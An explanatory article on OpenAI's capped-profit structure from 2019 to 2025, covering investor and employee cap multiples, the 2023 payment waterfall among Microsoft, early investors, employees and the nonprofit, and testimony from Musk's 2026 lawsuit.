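# Profit caps and staged profit-sharing in AI companies

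## What a profit cap is and why OpenAI adopted one

A profit cap is a contractual limit on the total that an investor can receive from an investment. Once the investor has received that sum, any further money goes to another party named in the contract, such as a charity. The main real-world example is OpenAI, which capped the returns of its investors and employees from March 2019 to October 2025 and assigned everything above the caps to the nonprofit that controls it.

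### Ordinary shares and capped claims

An ordinary share entitles its owner to a percentage of whatever the company pays out. Someone who owns 10% of the shares gets 10% of every payout for as long as the company exists, with no maximum. OpenAI now has shares of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all its stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

A capped claim works much the same way at first. The holder takes an agreed part of each payout until the payments add up to a fixed sum, and after that receives nothing. OpenAI expressed this sum as a multiple of the money invested (the cap multiple).

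Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, compared capped equity to a bond in a Stanford talk, *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (Stanford eCorner, 2023). Once the company has paid off a bond, it is gone, so OpenAI had a finite obligation to its investors, whereas a normal company has an infinite one. The comparison fits how the investors' claim ends better than it fits the terms they accept before then. A company that issues a bond owes fixed payments on fixed dates, but OpenAI's first capped investors accepted much weaker terms. According to OpenAI's (2019) announcement of the scheme, they signed agreements that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Because they took a shareholder's risks for a limited return, the cap had to be high.

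TechCrunch gave a simple example on the day of that announcement. An investor who puts in $10 million under a 100x cap can receive at most $1 billion. Suppose also that the $10 million buys 10% of all payouts, and that a charity receives the investor's share once the cap is reached.

| Company's total payouts | Ordinary 10% share receives | 10% claim with a 100x cap receives | Charity receives because of the cap |
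|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The two holdings pay the same amount until the company's total payouts reach $10 billion. After that, the ordinary shareholder still receives ten cents of every dollar, while the capped investor receives nothing more. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the charity would receive $49 billion that would have gone to the investor without the cap.

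An investor who pays *I* dollars for a share *s* of payouts, under a cap multiple *m*, receives the smaller of *s* × *D* and *m* × *I*, where *D* is everything the company has paid out so far. The cap therefore starts to matter when *D* reaches *m* × *I* / *s*. The quantity *I* / *s* is the value of the whole company at the price the investor paid, $100 million in this example. So if the investor's share stays constant, a 100x cap has no effect until the company has paid out 100 times what it was worth when the investor bought in. The same multiple barely limits a late investor, since someone who bought in at a value of $100 billion would reach it only after payouts of $10 trillion.

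### Revenue, profit and distributions

OpenAI called itself a "capped-profit" company, which is a little misleading because the scheme didn't limit the company's profit. Profit is easy to confuse with revenue and distributions. Revenue is what customers pay, profit is what remains of revenue after costs, and distributions are the money the company actually pays out to the people who hold claims on it.

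Only the money an investor receives counts toward the cap. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of services in a year and spends $15 billion to provide them, making a profit of $5 billion. It keeps $4 billion to build data centres and distributes $1 billion. The investor with the 10% claim gets $100 million, which counts toward the cap. The company could double its sales or its prices the following year without breaching the cap. Even after every investor had reached the cap, the company could earn as much as before, and only the recipients of the money would change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the for-profit subsidiary could make and distribute profit, while binding legal commitments capped the part that went to investors and employees.

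A company that reinvests its earnings can be very profitable for years without bringing its investors any closer to their caps. The decision to pay out therefore matters a great deal. In 2019, OpenAI allowed only a minority of its nonprofit's board members to hold a financial stake at any one time, and only members without a stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

### Waterfall, tranche and residual

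A company with many investors and several caps needs a rule for who gets each dollar it distributes. A waterfall is the contractual order in which the company pays holders of different claims. Each stage, called a tranche, has its own recipients and percentages. Once the recipients in one tranche have received the full amount due to them, the remaining money goes to the next. The residual is whatever is left after every capped claim has been paid in full.

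Private equity funds have long used waterfalls, which pay out money in stages. Investors usually get their money back first, then a minimum return on it. After a catch-up payment to the fund's manager, the two sides split all further gains without a cap, commonly 80% to the investors and 20% to the manager. OpenAI borrowed this structure but changed the final stage, so that investors who had reached their caps got nothing more and any remaining money belonged entirely to the nonprofit.

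OpenAI's early investors are therefore not quite shareholders. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* more accurately describes their holdings as profit-sharing interests rather than traditional equity stakes, but it makes the common mistake of applying the 100x cap to all investors and employees. OpenAI set that cap only for its first round of investors and negotiated the others separately.

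### From nonprofit to limited partnership

Altman, Sutskever, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted, in the words of their founding statement, to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its donors do not get their money back. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Musk gave $38 million of the cash, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

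By early 2017 the founders had concluded that this would not be nearly enough. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They now thought this would take vast amounts of computing power. In a March 2024 account of the period, OpenAI (2024) put the need at billions of dollars per year, far more than anyone involved expected to raise in donations. Late in 2017 the founders, including Musk, agreed to create a for-profit entity. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others refused, and he left in February 2018.

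OpenAI published that account while it was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had reason to stress his agreement. But it could quote Musk himself on the need for money. In December 2018 he wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

By then Altman was already showing investors a new plan. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about it late in 2018 over dinner with Altman and a retired Microsoft executive. As GeekWire reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Scott testified that he learned that evening of a $500 million funding round and the "capped profit" structure that came with it. He called the structure "surprising and interesting" and said he had never seen one like it. Sutskever said in his Stanford talk that, to his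 knowledge, it was unique in the world. Neither man was a disinterested expert on corporate law, and capped returns are as old as lending. But Scott had not seen a capped return that offered the upside of a start-up investment, with a charity entitled to the profits above the cap.

OpenAI announced its new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold a financial interest without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. Most of the staff, around 100 people, now worked for the partnership. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The initial round raised somewhat over $100 million, well short of the figure Scott remembered.

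### The two reasons

OpenAI gave two reasons for the scheme in its announcement. The first was its need for capital. It expected to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. In a later history, OpenAI recalled an estimate that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. Donors would not supply that much, and investors would not do so without a prospect of return. A nonprofit also could not offer employees equity, as rival employers could, but capped claims let OpenAI offer them something close to the equity of a start-up. According to Sutskever, the founders also held capped equity, except for Altman, who had none.

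OpenAI's second reason explains why it adopted a cap, since an ordinary company with ordinary shares could have met its need for capital. If it succeeded in building AGI, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to its investors and employees, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. Returns beyond the caps would therefore belong to the nonprofit. Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had met its obligations, perhaps at about the time when very capable computers were causing great economic disruption.

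Altman was blunter in interviews. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposing the company's later restructuring, collects several of his remarks. In 2020 he said that a successful AGI project might capture all future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In 2023 he recalled that OpenAI had failed to raise enough as a nonprofit and so needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". The letter is advocacy, but Altman made both remarks before OpenAI proposed the restructuring, and they are consistent with what the company wrote in 2019.

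The two aims conflict because a higher cap attracts more money but leaves less for the public. OpenAI justified 100x by the risks its first investors were taking, and it expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. TechCrunch thought a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals, and it reported a worry that the returns were limited "in name only". Years later, the presenter of *Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode, worked through the same $10 million example and laughed at the words "at most" before the $1 billion figure.

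Whether the cap would leave much for the public depends mostly on how much money one expects OpenAI to make. Under a 100x cap, investors who put $100 million into a first round could receive up to $10 billion. "Orders of magnitude more" than that means at least $1 trillion, of which the investors' share would be at most 1%. Someone who expected such sums could regard the cap as generous to investors and still think that nearly everything would go to the public. TechCrunch, which considered AGI nowhere near, likened the offer to favourable terms on land on Mars. If OpenAI turned out to be very successful but had only a few billion dollars to distribute over its lifetime, investors could take all or nearly all of it without reaching the cap.

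OpenAI also left itself room to revise the arrangement. It wrote that it hoped the structure would work until its mission was complete, but that it might update the implementation as the world changed. It said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. That commitment did not cover the cap, which was part of the implementation.

### Outline of events after March 2019

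- July 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced at the same time that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider.
- 2021: Microsoft invested again. Its investments from 2019 to 2023 totalled $13 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for the period between the first deal and the third.
- January 2023: Microsoft made its third and largest investment, a deal of $10 billion over several years. OpenAI (2023) wrote on this occasion that it "remains a capped-profit company".
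- October 2025: OpenAI carried out a recapitalization, in which it exchanged the capped claims and the nonprofit's residual for ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control.
- April and May 2026: Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, and put many of the scheme's terms on the public record. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Musk's lawyer said that he would appeal.

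## How large each cap was

OpenAI capped profits at 100 times the money invested only for its first round. Microsoft invested later, with caps of 20x and then 6x, and supplied about 99% of the outside money up to early 2023 that can be matched to a cap. Many accounts give only the 100x figure. In May 2026, for example, the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times their initial investment, and named Microsoft as one of the first investors.

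Most of the figures for Microsoft and the staff come from Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an online dossier on Musk's lawsuit. It summarises the January 2026 order in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial (docket 390) and a pretrial statement from February 2026 (docket 427). A summary is weaker evidence than the court documents themselves, but trial testimony supports its total for Microsoft. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) is the source for that testimony and for the figures for the nonprofit and for all holders together.

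The table lists each holder's target redemption amount, the contract's term for the dollar sum at which a capped claim is fully paid. The amounts are as of January 2023, before yearly increases of 20% that were due to start in 2025.

| Holder | Date | Put in | Cap multiple | Target redemption amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | First round, before July 2019 | $20 million | 100x | $2 billion |
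| Khosla Ventures | First round | $50 million | 100x | $5 billion (calculated) |
| Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman) | First round | $50 million | 100x | $5 billion (calculated) |
| A Y Combinator fund | First round | $10 million | 100x | $1 billion (calculated) |
| Trust of Paul Buchheit | First round | $3 million | 100x | $300 million (calculated) |
| Microsoft | July 2019 | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion |
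| Microsoft | March 2021 | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion |
| Microsoft | January 2023 | $10 billion | 6x | $60 billion |
| Aestas (employees) | January 2023 | Work, not money | None | $150 billion |
| OpenAI nonprofit | Terms of 2023 | Assets valued at $60.8 million | 100x | $6.08 billion |

Each of the four calculated amounts is the investor's investment multiplied by the first round's 100x cap. Press reports of the trial exhibit give a target redemption amount only for Michigan, which is exactly 100 times what Michigan invested.

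### The first round and the Michigan stake

The five first-round investors in the table put in a total of $133 million, which fits the "somewhat over $100 million" that OpenAI raised at the start. At a 100x cap, they could receive at most $13.3 billion combined.

The exhibit made news because of the University of Michigan's stake. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* reported the $2 billion target and concluded that the stake "is now worth two billion dollars". The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* also reported $2 billion, but as an estimate of the stake's value once OpenAI's shares started trading on the stock market.

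The $2 billion target was a cap on Michigan's return, but both reports treat it as the value of Michigan's stake. The target was the same on the day Michigan invested, when OpenAI had no commercial product, and it would have stayed the same if the company had failed and paid Michigan nothing. By May 2026 it no longer applied, because OpenAI had exchanged the capped claims for ordinary shares in October 2025. The stake's current value depends on how many shares Michigan received and on their price, and it could be well above or below $2 billion.

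Michigan, unlike Musk, was never a donor. Its $20 million bought a capped claim on the for-profit partnership, which could have paid out without the 2025 conversion. The Next Web mistakenly wrote that without the conversion, the money would have remained a contribution to a nonprofit. A full payout would have been large even for Michigan, whose endowment was about $17.9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's caps never applied to the university's separate $180 million commitment to Hydrazine Capital, a venture fund led by Altman.

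Khosla Ventures' stake gives a better idea of how tight a 100x cap could be. According to Fortune (2026), the firm paid $50 million for 5% of OpenAI. At the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, an uncapped 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, compared with Khosla's cap of $5 billion. Later investors would have diluted the stake, but even a quarter of it would be worth about twice the cap. The cap, which many people in 2019 thought too high to matter, would therefore have cost Khosla a great deal of money if OpenAI eventually paid out sums in line with its valuation.

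### Microsoft's three caps

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced the 100x cap, it accepted a cap of 20x. That was already within the range of 10x to 20x that TechCrunch had suggested in March. No formula tied the cap to OpenAI's valuation. OpenAI had expected caps to fall as it made progress, but such a large drop in four months suggests that bargaining also mattered.

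Microsoft's second investment came in March 2021. In a February email during the negotiations, quoted by Gizmodo from the trial documents, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The multiple still fell to 6x, for a target of $12 billion on $2 billion. Altman said publicly that year that the cap was in "single digits now", without giving the number. The press did not report the investment until January 2023. This may help explain why the 100x figure stuck, since it was the only multiple OpenAI had advertised.

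In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, again at 6x. Its three targets add up to $92 billion on $13 billion invested, an average of about 7x. If the 100x cap had applied to Microsoft, the limit would have been $1.3 trillion.

The $92 billion total is well supported. Microsoft's management gave the same figure in a January 2023 memo to the company's board, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about it at the trial. When Molo remarked that the figure was "not bad", Nadella told him to write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" instead. As with Michigan, some coverage made the sum sound like a forecast. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a return that Microsoft "targeted", and Luciano-Adams called it an expected return. The $92 billion was the most Microsoft could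 receive on its capped claims before the yearly increases, though the word "target" in the contract makes it easy to mistake for a forecast.

The cap also covered only part of what Microsoft stood to gain, so the cap multiple is a poor measure of its total return. Ithildin notes that each investment came with a joint development agreement, under which Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and could build products on its technology. Money that Microsoft earned by renting computers to OpenAI or selling its Copilot assistant was not a distribution from OpenAI, so it did not count toward the $92 billion. Nadella also pointed to Microsoft's costs, which included heavy spending on computing capacity beyond the $13 billion.

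Microsoft invested a further $750 million in late 2024. Ithildin gives no separate target for that money, and the 2023 totals do not include it.

### The employees' units

OpenAI's employees had the largest cap. On 23 January 2023, the same month as Microsoft's third investment, Aestas, LLC, the company through which employees hold their claims, became entitled to a target redemption amount of $150 billion, about 1.6 times Microsoft's total cap. Employees earned their claims by working, so their cap could not be set as a multiple of an investment, and the parties fixed a dollar amount for the whole group.

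Each employee holds units in Aestas, and the number they hold determines their share of what Aestas receives. If all units ranked equally, someone with 0.01% of them could receive at most $15 million of the $150 billion. The company agreement adopted on 10 April 2023 sets stricter conditions than the word "equity" might suggest (Aestas, 2023).

Units vest over four years, meaning that employees earn the right to keep them over that time. Nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the units do, and the rest vest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. An employee who received 1,200 units would have 300 after one year and 25 more each month after that, so one who left after two and a half years would keep 750 and lose 450. Any later grant vests over its own four years. The company may agree on a different schedule with any individual.

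When an employee leaves OpenAI, Aestas may require that person to withdraw as a member. The person then loses any unvested units, but has no right to be bought out of the vested ones and can only wait for distributions. Under the April 2023 text, a departing member also had 60 days to sign a general release giving up all legal claims against Aestas and its other members. A member who did not sign lost all their units, including vested ones.

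Employees also needed the company's prior consent for any transfer of their units, direct or indirect, and a transfer that broke the rules was void. Some sales were barred regardless, such as one that would leave Aestas with more than 2,000 holders of record or turn it into a publicly traded partnership for tax purposes. The number of holders matters because a large number can bring reporting duties under US securities law.

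A buyer who got consent took over the seller's economic position, including any obligation to return distributions, so a sale didn't create a new cap based on the price the buyer paid. Suppose an employee's units could still bring in at most $5 million, and an outside investor bought them for $1 million. The investor would in effect have a 5x cap, whatever multiple OpenAI was offering new investors at the time. The units would become less attractive as their price approached the maximum they could still pay.

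The agreement did not promise the $150 billion to the staff. According to the notice on its first page, the company might never make a profit, its duty to OpenAI's mission came before any obligation to make one, and it could reinvest all its cash flow in research without owing its members anything.

### The nonprofit's own capped claim

The nonprofit had a capped claim as well as the residual, though most descriptions of the scheme mention only the residual. It received the capped claim in return for transferring all its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property to the for-profit company in 2019. The 2023 agreement valued that intellectual property at $60.8 million and set the nonprofit's target redemption amount at $6.08 billion. This was 100 times the valuation, the same multiple the first investors had.

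David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, thought the nonprofit would get too little. He pointed out that it would receive about 2.2% of all the capped payments, while Microsoft would receive about 15 times as much. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times more important.

Measured in dollars, Microsoft had put in more than 200 times as much as the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's claim was more generous per dollar. But the $60.8 million valuation of the nonprofit's contribution was low for the work of a laboratory in which Microsoft was willing to invest $1 billion within months. According to tax filings that OpenAI (2025) cited in its motion for summary judgment, the nonprofit received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. At that valuation, the same 100x multiple would have given it a claim of $13.3 billion.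 However, money spent on research is not a reliable measure of what the research is worth, and some of those donations arrived after the transfer.

Schizer's comparison also leaves out the residual, which belonged to the nonprofit alone. The 2.2% therefore fairly describes the nonprofit's position only if one thinks OpenAI would never have paid out enough to reach the residual.

### Adding up to $275 billion

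Under the 2023 agreement, the target redemption amounts totaled $275 billion. Luciano-Adams describes this as the amount OpenAI needed to make to repay its investors, but only the money it distributed counted toward the total. The known holders' claims compare with the total as follows.

| Holder | Target redemption amount | Share of $275 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas (employees) | $150 billion | 54.5% |
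| Microsoft | $92 billion | 33.5% |
| Five first-round investors | $13.3 billion | 4.8% |
| OpenAI nonprofit | $6.08 billion | 2.2% |
| Unaccounted for | $13.6 billion | 5.0% |

The known claims add up to $261.4 billion, about $13.6 billion short of the total of about $275 billion. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Schizer put the nonprofit's share at 2.22%, which would make the total closer to $274 billion and the gap about $12.5 billion.

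The remaining $13.6 billion presumably belonged to other investors. They are unlikely to have been first-round investors with 100x caps, because they would have had to invest about another $136 million, making the first round about twice as large as OpenAI reported. It is more likely that they invested between 2019 and 2023 at lower multiples. A total cap of $13.6 billion corresponds to an investment of $680 million at 20x, Microsoft's first multiple, or about $2.3 billion at 6x.

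The first-round investors, with their famous 100x cap, had less than a twentieth of the total, and employees and Microsoft together had 88%, whoever held the remainder. Lowering the employees' $150 billion cap would have brought the nonprofit's residual much closer than lowering the 100x multiple. Even cutting the multiple to 20x for the five first-round investors would have brought the residual only $10.6 billion closer.

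Two other figures in circulation do not fit the table. The first is an overall cap "north of $250 billion", which Ithildin attributes to the judge's order and lists under March 2019. The amount fits the $275 billion total of 2023, but it is not plausible for 2019. The known claims from 2019 are those of the first-round investors, Microsoft's first $20 billion and perhaps the nonprofit's $6.08 billion, or about $39 billion in all. For the total to pass $250 billion, employees would have needed more than $210 billion, well above what they had four years later. The dossier entry is mainly about the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology in 2019, which is probably why the later cap figure appears under that date.

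The second figure is a $500 billion cap on Microsoft's first investment, which The Verge quoted from a filing by Musk's lawyers. That cap would be 500 times the investment, five times the multiple the earliest investors got, and would exceed all holders' combined claims in 2023. In the dossier's summary of the court documents, the cap on that investment is $20 billion. Musk's side also used the lower numbers at trial, where Molo asked Nadella about the $92 billion and Schizer based his percentages on the $275 billion total. It is unclear where the $500 billion figure came from, but it cannot have been the cap under the 2023 agreement.

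## Who was paid first: the stages of OpenAI's 2023 profit-sharing agreement

The 2023 agreement put a small group of early investors first, then gave Microsoft most of each payout until it had its money back, and left the nonprofit's residual until last. This order would have affected how much holders received only if OpenAI paid out less than $275 billion in total, the amount needed for every holder to reach its full cap.

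### The stages

Much of what the public knows about the order of payment comes from Fortune (2023), whose reporters saw documents for Microsoft's third investment shortly before the deal closed. Investors called "first close partners" would recover their principal first. Microsoft would then receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its own investment, which would come to $13 billion. After that, its share would fall to 49%, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, and its total payout would be capped at $92 billion.

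The parties had not yet signed when Fortune saw the documents, so they could still have changed the percentages. But the caps in the documents, $92 billion and $150 billion, match those in the court record, which makes late changes to the other terms less likely. Fortune assigned the $150 billion cap to venture capitalists who were buying shares from employees, while the court record assigns it to Aestas, the employees' company. These accounts are compatible because anyone who bought employees' units shared the employees' cap.

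Fortune described the percentages as shares of profits, but the table applies them to distributions because only distributions counted toward the caps. The first close partners are assumed to be the five known first-round investors, who had put in $133 million.

| Stage | Microsoft's share | Other recipients | Ends when total distributions reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors recover their money | 0% | 100% to those investors | $0.13 billion |
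| Microsoft recovers $13 billion | 75% | 25% to other capped holders | $17.5 billion |
| Microsoft reaches $92 billion | 49% | 51% to other capped holders | $178.7 billion |
| Other holders reach their caps | 0% | 100% to other capped holders | $275 billion |
| Residual | 0% | 100% to the nonprofit | No limit |

Microsoft receives 75 cents of each dollar OpenAI distributes until it has recovered $13 billion, which takes $17.3 billion in distributions. It then receives 49 cents of each dollar until it has collected another $79 billion and reached its cap, which takes a further $161.2 billion in distributions.

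According to Luciano-Adams, Schizer testified that OpenAI had to pay every target redemption amount before the nonprofit's residual began. In this example, when Microsoft reaches its $92 billion cap, the other holders have received about $87 billion of the $183 billion due to them. The residual begins only after OpenAI pays them the remaining $96 billion, most of which goes to employees.

### How far ahead the early investors were

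In January 2023, Fortune could not tell whether the "first close partners" were Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation or some later group. A 2026 trial exhibit makes it more likely that the term meant the early investors. According to Particle News' *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, the exhibit put the University of Michigan and other early backers ahead of Microsoft in any distribution. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) also reported that Michigan was ahead of Microsoft.

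The coverage of the exhibit does not make clear how much of the early investors' claim would be paid first. If it was only their principal, they would take the first $133 million, which would barely delay Microsoft's payments. If it was their whole claim, they would take the first $13.3 billion, and Microsoft would get nothing from a total payout of $10 billion. Fortune's documents specified principal, and the exhibit is compatible with that, so principal seems the better assumption.

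There may also have been more early investors than the five known ones. GeekWire reported that a Microsoft executive named Wetter acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the for-profit's capital. If this was true after the $10 billion deal, everyone else had put in about $265 million, twice what the five invested. The holders of the unidentified $13.6 billion in caps would then have invested around $130 million, so their caps would be close to 100 times their investment. The reported size of the first round is evidence against this, and 98% is a rounded figure. But if these holders were early investors, they may have ranked ahead of Microsoft too.

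Microsoft received its cloud income even earlier, because OpenAI had to pay for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, before it could have any profit to distribute to investors, including Microsoft. In his testimony, Nadella listed these payments among Microsoft's returns from the partnership, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI Witnesses Defend Evolving Partnership* (2026).

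### Why 49% was not ownership

The 49% was Microsoft's share of each dollar that OpenAI distributed during one stage. It did not give Microsoft 49% of the votes or of the company's value, and it was set to end when Microsoft reached its cap. If OpenAI had distributed a total of $1 trillion, an ordinary shareholder with a constant 49% would have received $490 billion, while Microsoft would have received $92 billion.

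The 49% figure poorly describes even Microsoft's cumulative share of the payouts. Under the stages in the table, Microsoft receives 74% of the first $10 billion and 53% of the first $100 billion. Its cumulative share falls to 49% only at about $188 billion, by which time it has reached its cap and stopped receiving payments.

OpenAI added to the confusion. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that OpenAI's website used to call Microsoft a "minority owner". In December 2023 OpenAI changed the wording to say that Microsoft had only an interest in profits. Chan Loui thought OpenAI was responding to questions from competition authorities, which would have given it a reason to play down Microsoft's position. But the payment terms support the corrected wording.

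A share of profits can still come with considerable influence. Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft effectively had the right to approve major corporate transactions, though he said it had never rejected a request. Musk's lawyers argued that these rights amounted to control.

Microsoft did not receive ordinary equity until the recapitalization of October 2025. OpenAI said Microsoft's stake was then about 27%, or 32.5% excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. Siegler had argued a year earlier that a 49% share of profits would not convert one-to-one into equity. The 32.5% figure is much closer to Microsoft's 33.5% share of all the capped claims than to 49%, though this may be a coincidence.

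### The companies the money passed through

OpenAI reorganised its companies around the time of the 2023 deal. It formed OpenAI Global, LLC on 28 December 2022 and transferred the investors' interests to it from the original partnership, OpenAI LP. It added a holding company, OpenAI Holdings, LLC, in March 2023. Ithildin describes these companies using the court filings.

1. The money started at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the operating company that employed the staff.
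2. OpenAI OpCo paid OpenAI Global, which had only two members, Microsoft and OAI Corporation. Microsoft took its share here.
3. OAI Corporation received the rest and passed it to its sole owner, OpenAI Holdings.
4. OpenAI Holdings paid its own members, which included Aestas and various individuals. Aestas then paid the employees.

A California filing by OpenAI (2026) still listed Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the members of OpenAI Global and put OpenAI Global's share of OpenAI OpCo at 99%.

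OpenAI Global had only two members, so it could not have paid the nonprofit or the first-round investors directly. Their money must have come through OAI Corporation, most likely by way of OpenAI Holdings. Payments to Microsoft passed through two OpenAI companies, while payments to employees passed through four and then through Aestas.

The nonprofit controlled the for-profit companies through OpenAI GP, L.L.C., a company whose purpose was to exercise that control. This did not entitle the nonprofit to earlier payment. It would receive its residual only after the group had paid everyone else.

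### What each party would receive

The public record leaves several terms open, so an example needs some assumptions:

- The caps stay at their January 2023 amounts, without the 20% yearly increases due from 2025.
- The five known first-round investors recover their $133 million first, and the rest of their claim ranks alongside those of the other capped holders.
- While Microsoft takes 75% or 49%, the other capped holders divide the remainder in proportion to what they are still owed.
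- The nonprofit's own capped claim of $6.08 billion takes part in this division.
- No company in the chain keeps any money or pays tax on it. In reality tax could matter, because OAI became a corporation in September 2023, and US corporations generally pay tax on their income before passing it to their owners.

Suppose OpenAI distributes $10 billion in total. The first-round investors take $133 million, which leaves $9.867 billion. Microsoft gets 75% of that, or $7.4 billion, and the other holders divide about $2.5 billion. The 49% share does not apply because Microsoft has not yet recovered its $13 billion.

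With $100 billion, OpenAI completes the 75% stage after $17.5 billion and has $82.5 billion left. Microsoft receives 49% of that, or $40.4 billion, on top of the $13 billion it has already recovered. The table shows the results for all four totals, in billions of dollars.

| Recipient | Total of $10 billion | Total of $100 billion | Total of $275 billion | Total of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
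| Five first-round investors | 0.3 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Microsoft | 7.4 | 53.4 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Employees (Aestas) | 2.0 | 38.1 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Unidentified capped holders | 0.2 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI nonprofit | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 731.1 |

If distributions total $1 trillion, the nonprofit receives about $731 billion, made up of its capped claim of $6.08 billion and a residual of $725 billion. The other holders' caps add up to $268.9 billion, so once total distributions *D* have reached $275 billion, the nonprofit's total is *D* minus $268.9 billion. It overtakes Microsoft's total when *D* reaches about $361 billion, and the nonprofit has received more than half of all distributions once *D* passes $538 billion.

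The figures in the two right-hand columns depend very little on the assumed order of payment. In those columns, every capped holder has already received its full amount, so only the size of the caps matters. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine independently estimated the total at about $272 billion, close to Schizer's figure, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Using Levine's total would raise the nonprofit's $731 billion by only $3 billion.

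The figures for smaller payouts are less certain. If the first-round investors were entitled to their whole $13.3 billion before Microsoft received anything, they would take all of a $10 billion payout, and Microsoft would get $47 billion of a $100 billion payout instead of $53.4 billion. The nonprofit's $1.5 billion is also uncertain. If its capped claim ranked behind all the others, it would receive nothing until OpenAI had distributed $268.9 billion.

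### Schizer's objection and Nadella's reply

Schizer's testimony that the nonprofit would get only about 2.2% refers to the first $275 billion in payouts. In the example, the nonprofit gets less than 1% of the first $10 billion because Microsoft's 75% share leaves little for everyone else. If payouts total $1 trillion, the nonprofit's share is 73%.

Schizer accepted that a nonprofit might bring in investors, partly because equity helps attract talent. But he said it must not create value that "makes other people rich but doesn't sufficiently fund the nonprofit". He also said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 without adequately evaluating what it received in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume.

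On cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether OpenAI lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. The $200 billion is weak evidence about the 2023 terms because it is the value of ordinary shares that the nonprofit received in 2025, after OpenAI had become far more valuable.

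OpenAI's expert John Coates, a Harvard law professor, rejected Schizer's view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. He said that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. This is a reasonable criticism of the comparison between Microsoft's $92 billion and the nonprofit's $6.08 billion, because the ratio of the two payouts does not show what either party's contribution was worth or whether the nonprofit received a fair price.

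Nadella replied that Microsoft's return could have been "zero" or "negative", and acknowledged that the company could have lost the $10 billion it invested in 2023. He said Microsoft had also taken risks beyond the money. He called the investment a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so its own AI teams had to make do with less computing power. It was also relying on OpenAI to develop much of its core technology.

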